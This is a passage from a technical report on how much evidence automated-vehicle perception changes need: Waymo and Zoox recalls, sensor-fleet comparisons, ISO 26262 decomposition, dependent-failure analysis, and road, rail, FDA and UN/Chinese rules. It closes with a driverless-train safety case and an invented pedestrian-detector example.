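The flood recall concerned the response to a correct detection. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo states that on faster roads the car may slow but not stop "in response to detecting" a flooded lane that may be too deep to cross. A better sensor would not have helped unless it also measured the depth. An earlier recall was similar. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus retracted its stop arm. The car had evidently detected something,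 though perhaps not that the arm was still out.

Waymo did not specify whether a perception failure led to its June recall. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* quotes the company's explanation that the car gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognize the construction zone. The first would be a planning error and the second a perception failure, and they need different repairs. The cause field is empty in the amended recall report, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

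According to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), Waymo installed software from 16 June meant to detect these zones and keep the cars out of them. The eleven closed-lane incidents of October and November came after this update. They may have had other causes, and the November recall also covers the sixth-generation system, which the June recall did not. Still, they are strong evidence that the update had not solved the wider problem of recognizing and avoiding closed lanes. An assessor who assumed in June that a repair nearly always improves a system would have had little reason to expect these incidents.

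Waymo then changed the operating domain by taking its cars off freeways altogether. Very little evidence is needed to show that this remedy works, because a car that never drives on a freeway cannot enter a closed freeway lane. However, it ends freeway service and does not show whether the software has improved.

### Zoox and the smoke

The clearest perception failure among the recalls is Zoox's. Zoox, which Amazon owns, runs robotaxis with cameras, lidar, radar and thermal cameras. On 20 June 2026, one of them drove into thick smoke in Las Vegas. According to Quartz (2026), the smoke hid a fire scene that nobody had yet closed off with traffic cones. The car, which had no passengers, braked sharply as it tried to get clear, and stopped. A Zoox employee backed it out remotely, and nobody was hurt.

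In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox states that its software may not detect and respond to heavy smoke in certain situations, particularly at active emergency scenes. The report names no defective sensor. The car had several kinds of sensor, but this does not help if the software does not recognize smoke as a reason to stay away. Radar can detect a parked fire engine through smoke, but that alone does not establish that firefighters are working there. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) notes that the head of NHTSA had complained a week earlier of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars getting in the way of emergency crews.

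Zoox's remedy was an update that adds smoke detection, according to Transport Topics' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke*. The company had found no other event of this kind in its history, which suggests the problem is rare but also means that the fleet's record can hardly confirm the repair. By the zero-failure rule, showing that the new software fails in at most one smoke scene in 100 would take about 300 smoke scenes without a failure. Because the fleet has only 105 cars and one known event, these scenes would have to be staged or simulated. The new function will also produce false alarms, for instance if it classifies steam from a street vent as smoke.

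*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes a rare case in which a stopped Zoox car might lose track of a person lying right beside it and drive off. Zoox pointed out that if a collision had put the person there, a separate system would detect the impact and alert its remote staff. That system provides redundancy only for people the car has already hit, so it would not protect someone who had fallen over next to a waiting car.

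The company had not replaced a sensor in any of these recalls by the end of November. Software updates and limits on driving are much quicker and cheaper, and for most of the failures they also address the more likely cause. The recalls therefore provide almost no evidence about whether a new kind of sensor would have helped.

### Comparing fleets with different sensors

Comparing Tesla's crash rate with Waymo's does not isolate the effect of lidar and radar, because the two fleets also differ in their software, their routes and who is responsible for driving. A Tesla driver can brake when FSD misses an obstacle, so many of its misses never become crashes. Suppose FSD missed ten obstacles per million km and the driver caught 95 per cent of them, while a driverless car missed one obstacle per 2 million km. Both fleets would have the same collision rate, although FSD missed 20 times as many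 obstacles per km.

Differences in weather can reverse a result. In this invented example, the fleet with several kinds of sensor is safer in both clear air and fog.

| | Cameras only | Several kinds of sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per million km in clear air | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Crashes per million km in fog | 10 | 5 |
| Share of driving in fog | 1% | 10% |
| Crashes per million km overall | 1.09 | 1.31 |

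Its overall crash rate is nevertheless 20 per cent higher, because its owners drive more in fog and may have bought the extra sensors for that reason. An analyst can correct for this only if the records include the distance driven in each kind of weather, which is harder to obtain than the number of crashes.

Comparisons of automatic braking systems in ordinary cars avoid some of these difficulties, since a human drives in either case. It is still hard to separate the effect of a sensor from the effects of other differences between cars. A carmaker that adds radar often puts it in more expensive models, which may also have better headlights and different owners. In the IIHS test with reflective clothing, a car with both radar and a camera failed to slow down for the dummy, so a car's list of sensors is a poor guide to how it will brake.

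The best comparison would use cars that differ only in the sensor. Cars of the same model built shortly before and after Tesla's change in 2021 come close, for as long as the older ones still used their radar. Tesla could match them by region, month and software version. But the comparison would need many more crashes than NHTSA has identified. If radar halved the rate of crashes in poor visibility, a study of two equally large groups would need about 49 crashes without radar and 24 with it to have an 80 per cent chance of showing a significant difference.

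Waymo could compare its fifth and sixth generations in the same cities, but it changed the vehicle along with the sensors, and its serious crashes are rare. A paired test on recorded drives would give both companies an answer sooner. An engineer can take recordings from cars that have radar, run the software with and without the radar data, and count the obstacles that only one version detects. The test is fair only if each version was trained for the sensors it uses.

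## What standards and regulators ask for

Engineers rarely decide alone how much evidence is enough. Car makers work to international standards, and regulators or independent assessors examine many changes to trains, aircraft and medical devices before they go into service. The rules on redundancy focus on whether the channels can fail together, and those on replacement mostly focus on how the new component compares with the old one.

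### Splitting a requirement between two channels

ISO 26262, the car safety standard for malfunctions, assigns each safety requirement a level from A to D. The level depends on how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily people could avoid it. Level D requires the most rigorous development. The category below A is QM ("quality management"), which requires only ordinary good engineering.

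Two elements can share a requirement if each could fulfil it alone. The standard then permits these combinations:

| Original level | Permitted levels for the two elements |
|---|---|
| D | C and A, B and B, or D and QM |
| C | B and A, or C and QM |
| B | A and A, or B and QM |
| A | A and QM |

If QM counts as 0 and levels A to D count as 1 to 4, the levels of the two parts always add up to the original level. A manufacturer whose pedestrian detection must meet level D could therefore build a camera channel and a lidar channel to level B each. This is attractive for neural networks because the standard's software methods, such as reviewing code and testing every branch, reveal little about a trained network.

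The split is valid only if engineers can show that the two elements are sufficiently independent, which two identical copies generally aren't. Otherwise, both elements must meet the original level. The split also doesn't change the target for random hardware failures, which at level D is fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours.

Aircraft makers follow a similar scheme in the guideline ARP4754, where A is the strictest level. If the loss of a function would be catastrophic, they can develop one of two independent items to level A and the other to level C, or both to level B.

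Neither scheme sets a numerical threshold for "sufficiently independent". The letter ratings describe how carefully people develop each element, so adding them up does not show how likely the elements are to fail together.

### What a dependent-failure analysis contains

ISO 26262 requires a dependent-failure analysis to support a claim that elements are independent. The analysis covers common-cause failures and cascading failures, in which one element's failure makes another fail. Engineers list the elements that the safety argument treats as independent, usually using a fault tree. They look for anything that could link these elements, judge whether each link is plausible, and either remove it or make the car respond safely. The standard groups the links into classes, shown here with examples from perception.

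| Kind of link | Example |
|---|---|
| Shared resource | Camera and lidar use the same power supply |
| Shared information | Both channels take their distances from the lidar |
| Environment | Fog weakens both signals |
| Shared development | Both networks learned from images that the same people labelled |
| Identical parts | Two cameras come from the same faulty batch |
| Communication | A faulty sensor floods the data network |
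| Unintended interface | Heat from one sensor disturbs its neighbour |

The analysis is normally qualitative, but IEC 61508, the general electronics standard, offers a way to quantify common causes among random hardware failures. Engineers score the design on questions about separation, diversity and staff training, then convert the score into the share of failures that channels have in common. For sensors, this share is between 1 and 10 per cent. Even the best score therefore corresponds to a correlation of about 0.01, which is far too high for the calculations Intel and Mobileye used to justify independent sensing systems.

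A checklist works well for finding a shared power supply, which is visible on a wiring diagram, but poorly for finding a gap in the training data that nobody has noticed. For recognition failures, an assessor should therefore also ask for a count of joint misses on the same labelled scenes, although a qualitative analysis can satisfy the standard without one.

Safety analysts may also assume independence. In *Safety analysis for ATO functions*, Foreste, Viacava and colleagues (2025) derived requirements for three modules of a European automated train and left perception to a separate analysis. They relied on existing safety barriers, such as the equipment that stops a train from speeding, and assumed these were fully independent of the new modules. That assumption is plausible for a separate speed-control system, but it would need evidence for two perception networks monitoring the same track.

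### Components that work as built and perceive wrongly

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a working camera system misses a pedestrian. Under this standard, engineers sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They test the known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The manufacturer must set the acceptance criterion and a validation target, such as a distance to drive without a certain kind of error.

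If a system's evaluation under ISO 21448 gives an inadequate result, the maker can improve the sensor or the algorithm, add a different kind of sensor, or restrict the operating domain, and must then repeat the evaluation. The standard thus allows both replacement and redundancy and leaves the choice to the maker.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds a life cycle for components with machine learning. Its four phases cover the choice and design of the AI system, the data, the safety analysis, and verification and validation. Each phase produces evidence for an argument that the component is safe. But Zeller and Schnitzer (2025) point out in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* that the document sets no AI safety requirements that a component must fulfil. A manufacturer that follows every phase must still decide how many missed detections are acceptable.

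UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, centres on the safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The standard has long lists of topics the safety case must address and pitfalls to avoid, and it requires an independent assessment. It also requires indicators that would show during operation if a claim in the safety case was false. For example, if a safety case relied on camera and lidar rarely missing the same pedestrian, the maker could track joint misses in recorded drives and revise the argument if they exceeded the assumed rate. UL 4600 does not prescribe particular sensors or set a pass mark.

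### Changing a component already in use

A change-impact analysis identifies what a change could affect. Under ISO 26262, engineers describe the change, list the requirements, analyses and tests that depend on the changed part, and repeat any analyses and tests that may no longer be valid. Regression testing repeats earlier tests to check that the change has not broken anything that worked before.

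In conventional software, a change to one function often leaves others untouched, so an impact analysis can save a great deal of retesting. When engineers retrain a network, an impact analysis can justify skipping very few of the tests that depend on the network's output. Engineers should also compare results image by image to find negative flips, which are images the old network got right and the new one gets wrong. If they retrained the network on images it had failed, they need fresh test images, because a better score on the retraining images is poor evidence of improvement elsewhere.

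ISO 26262 also allows a "proven in use" argument, based on a component's service record. The component and its conditions of use must be the same or very nearly the same, so a retrained network would hardly qualify. Level D requires 1.2 billion hours of service without a relevant incident, which gives only 70 per cent confidence that the rate is below one incident per billion hours. A million cars, each driven 300 hours a year, would take four years to accumulate those hours.

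UN Regulation No. 156 requires car makers to determine before each software update whether it affects any system that an authority has approved. China has a comparable mandatory standard, GB 44496-2024, which also covers over-the-air updates, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide.

Regulation (EU) No 402/2013 sets a formal test of whether a safety-related change to a European railway is significant. Whoever proposes the change must consider the consequences of a failure, the novelty and complexity of the change, and how easily the railway could monitor and reverse it. They must also consider recent changes that were too small to count as significant on their own, which is a sensible safeguard against a series of small losses of safety.

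A significant change needs a full risk assessment, which an independent body checks. The proposer can follow an accepted code of practice, compare the system with a similar one already in service, or estimate the risk explicitly. For a neural obstacle detector, explicit estimation seems the most likely choice, since there is little established practice to follow and a human driver is not a very similar system.

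### Equivalence in law

Under a 2017 French decree, a new or modified guided public transport system, such as a metro or tram, must be at least as safe overall as the existing system or comparable ones to be approved. This principle is called GAME, from "globalement au moins équivalent" (globally at least equivalent). France extended it to automated road transport in 2021.

The word "globally" means that an obstacle detector that misses more people than a driver would in fog, but far fewer at night, could pass if the total risk is no higher. That is reasonable if someone has measured how often each condition occurs, but passengers on a foggy line could still be worse off than before.

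In the United States, makers bring most mammography programs to market by showing "substantial equivalence" to a device already legally on sale. The new device must have the same intended use. If its technology differs, it must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the maker must show with data that it is as safe and effective as the older device. A maker that later changes its program needs a new clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

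Both tests require only that the new system be no worse than an existing one, so passing either one is not enough when the old component already misses its safety bound.

### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

Frequent retraining fits badly with a new application for each version. Since a law of December 2022, the FDA can approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The maker can then make the planned changes without a new application, provided that the device keeps its intended use. The FDA's guidance of December 2024 recommends three parts:

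- a description of the planned changes, specific enough for the maker to verify each one
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the update, with acceptance criteria fixed beforehand
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change and of all of them together

A plan might cover retraining a mammography program on images from a new type of X-ray machine. If the retrained program fails a criterion, the maker can't release it under the plan. To guard against drift, the law requires a company that wants to show equivalence to a device with such a plan to compare its own device with the version from before any planned changes.

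How much protection a plan gives depends on its criteria. If a plan required only that the average detection rate not fall, the newer version of Transpara would have passed for cancers found at screening, even though some of those cancers lost their top score. A better plan would also limit how many previously detected cancers an update misses and how many false alarms it adds.

### Rules for automated driving and aviation

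The UN, Chinese and European rules concern whole driving systems or machine learning in general. None requires a particular set of sensors.

| Rules | Position in early December 2026 | What they prescribe |
|---|---|---|
| UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Adopted in June 2026; countries still have to bring it into national law | Outcomes, testing and a safety case |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Counts as adopted on 30 January 2027 unless too many countries object | Largely the same, for countries that approve vehicles before sale |
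| China's GB 44721-2026 | Issued on 30 July 2026, in force from 1 July 2027 | Outcomes, a safety file and confirmation tests |
| EASA guidance on machine learning | Guidance from 2024; formal specifications proposed in November 2025 | A development process and its evidence |

The date for Regulation No. 185 follows from a formal notice by the United Nations (2026), which gives countries six months to object. The regulation is blocked only if more than a fifth of them do. The other UN text gives each country more discretion. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), members are expected to begin adopting all or part of it, and must give notice of the reason if they cannot.

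The central UN requirement is that an automated driving system pose no unreasonable risk and be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Manufacturers must explain how they apply this comparison. Draft guidance, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, describes the careful driver as a "technology-neutral comparator" and does not treat any single method of comparison as the best.

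Japan's representative told a UN session in March 2026 that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Makers must also show that their simulations are credible, and UN News (2026) reports that auditors will examine their safety management. Amendments proposed in June, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would have makers describe how a system responds to failures, whether by a fallback, redundancy, diverse systems or switching off automated functions. A camera-only car could therefore qualify if its maker can demonstrate that it is safe enough in fog or does not drive in it.

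China's standard covers cars, buses and trucks that drive themselves under defined conditions, with or without a person ready to take over. Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that makers must test in simulation, on test sites and on roads. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* adds that the systems must be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive driver, and that inspectors review the maker's safety file and run their own tests.

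A Chinese car blogger, 汽车显微镜 (2026), notes in *新国标对L3和L4级自动驾驶车辆分别提出了哪些硬件冗余要求？* that the draft named neither lidar nor radar. According to the article, an appendix instead set detection distances, including 130 metres ahead at 120 km/h. A car that brakes as soon as it detects an obstacle at that distance must decelerate at about 4.3 m/s² to stop in time, which its brakes can easily achieve. The blogger infers that cars without a fallback driver will in practice need three kinds of sensor. That may prove right as an engineering forecast of what will pass, but the standard does not require it.

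China is also preparing guidance on end-to-end driving models. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* lists six drafts on AI in vehicles, published for comment in November 2026. One covers developing end-to-end models and another covers testing them. These documents will not be mandatory.

EASA's 2024 aviation guidance covers machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them. It centers on "learning assurance", in which developers handle the data and the training process as carefully as aviation has long handled program code. They define the operating domain, show that the data represents it, keep the test data separate, and verify the model again once it runs on the aircraft's own hardware. EASA's November 2025 proposal would turn this approach into formal specifications, and a second proposal is to apply them to particular areas of aviation. A developer could use the method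 for a camera that reads taxiway signs, but would still need the ordinary aircraft safety assessment to find out how often the camera may miss one.

### A safety case for a driverless train

Siemens and its partners in the German research project safe.trAIn built an example safety case, described by Zeller and Schnitzer, for a driverless regional train that uses machine learning to detect obstacles. Railway standards do not yet cover how to develop machine learning models, so the project started from a list of 22 "AI safety concerns", which are known weaknesses of machine learning that could make the train less safe.

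Engineers first translate each concern into goals for this train. "Lack of robustness", for instance, has to cover fog and heavy rain, which would hardly matter for a vehicle inside a factory. They then write verifiable requirements, with thresholds where possible, and assign each to the development phase that produces the evidence for it.

| Phase | Example of a concern | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
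| System design | The operating domain is poorly specified | Process evidence that it is complete and consistent |
| Data preparation | Labels are wrong or the data is unrepresentative | Data-quality measures, some of which experts have to interpret |
| Training and verification | The network is not robust | Robustness tests and performance analysis |
| Software integration | The network does not work properly with other software | Established practice for safety-critical software |
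| System testing | The hardware is too slow, or real data differs from test data | Tests on the target hardware and test tracks, or running in the background of normal service |

After an independent assessment, the train could enter service, with continued monitoring. The project found ways to address 17 of the 22 concerns. It judged one irrelevant, a change over time in what counts as an obstacle, because people will look much the same throughout a train's life. Four remained open:

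- The project could not show that results from synthetic images carry over to real ones.
- It lacked sufficient methods to find rare cases and show that the network handles them.
- It did not work on the network's uncertainty.
- Methods exist to detect when conditions in service drift away from the training data, but nobody had yet applied them to this train.

The example is therefore a good and honest demonstration of how to organize a safety case, but it does not show that a driverless train can meet the requirements. The open concerns include rare cases and gaps in the data, which matter most for redundancy. The 22 concerns do not include the possibility that two channels fail on the same obstacle, so a train with a second detector would also need a dependent-failure analysis.

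The thresholds are another weak point. Zeller and Schnitzer acknowledge that engineers cannot always determine how a concern affects the safety of the whole train and then need expert judgement. A detector could pass every threshold without anyone having shown that it misses few enough people. The size of the argument is also a problem. Zeller and Schnitzer cite an earlier safety case for a pedestrian detector that was huge and still not clearly complete, even though the operating domain was very restricted.

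### Two files of evidence for one pedestrian detector

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car's camera network misses 40 pedestrians in 2,000 labelled night-time approaches. The maker can replace it with a retrained network, which detects 25 of those 40 pedestrians but misses 10 that the old network detected, for a total of 25 misses. Alternatively, the maker can keep the old network and add a lidar channel, which misses 60 pedestrians, including 12 that the camera also misses.

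| Evidence | Swapping the network | Adding the lidar channel |
|---|---|---|
| Impact on the rest of the car | Check everything that uses the network's labels, distances and timing | Check the same, plus the voting rule, power supply and computing load |
| Missed pedestrians | Compare both networks on the same approaches and examine the 10 new misses | Count the joint misses and examine all 12 |
| False alarms | Measure the new network's rate | Measure the rate after voting |
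| Shared causes | Repeat the analysis if the car has other channels | Carry out a full dependent-failure analysis |
| Loss of a sensor | Confirm that the existing response still works | Show that the car notices a dead or dirty lidar and responds safely |
| Whole-car tests | Repeat earlier tests and add new ones for the changed behaviour | Do the same, and include cases in which the channels disagree |
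| Service | Track errors by software version | Track errors by channel, and label samples of scenes to find joint misses |

If either channel can trigger the brakes, the lidar option leaves 12 misses and the swap leaves 25. But independent channels would share only about one miss (40 × 60 / 2,000 = 1.2), so the maker would have trouble claiming that the channels are independent enough to split a level D requirement. The maker may be able to learn why they fail together by examining the 12 cases. If most of them are people in dark clothes at long range, driving more slowly at night could help more than further work on either channel.

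The retrained network could pass a test of equivalence with the old one, provided its false alarms had not increased. But if the safety limit were one missed pedestrian in 100,000 approaches, both options would exceed it at least several hundredfold, and the maker would need another remedy before the car could drive at night.
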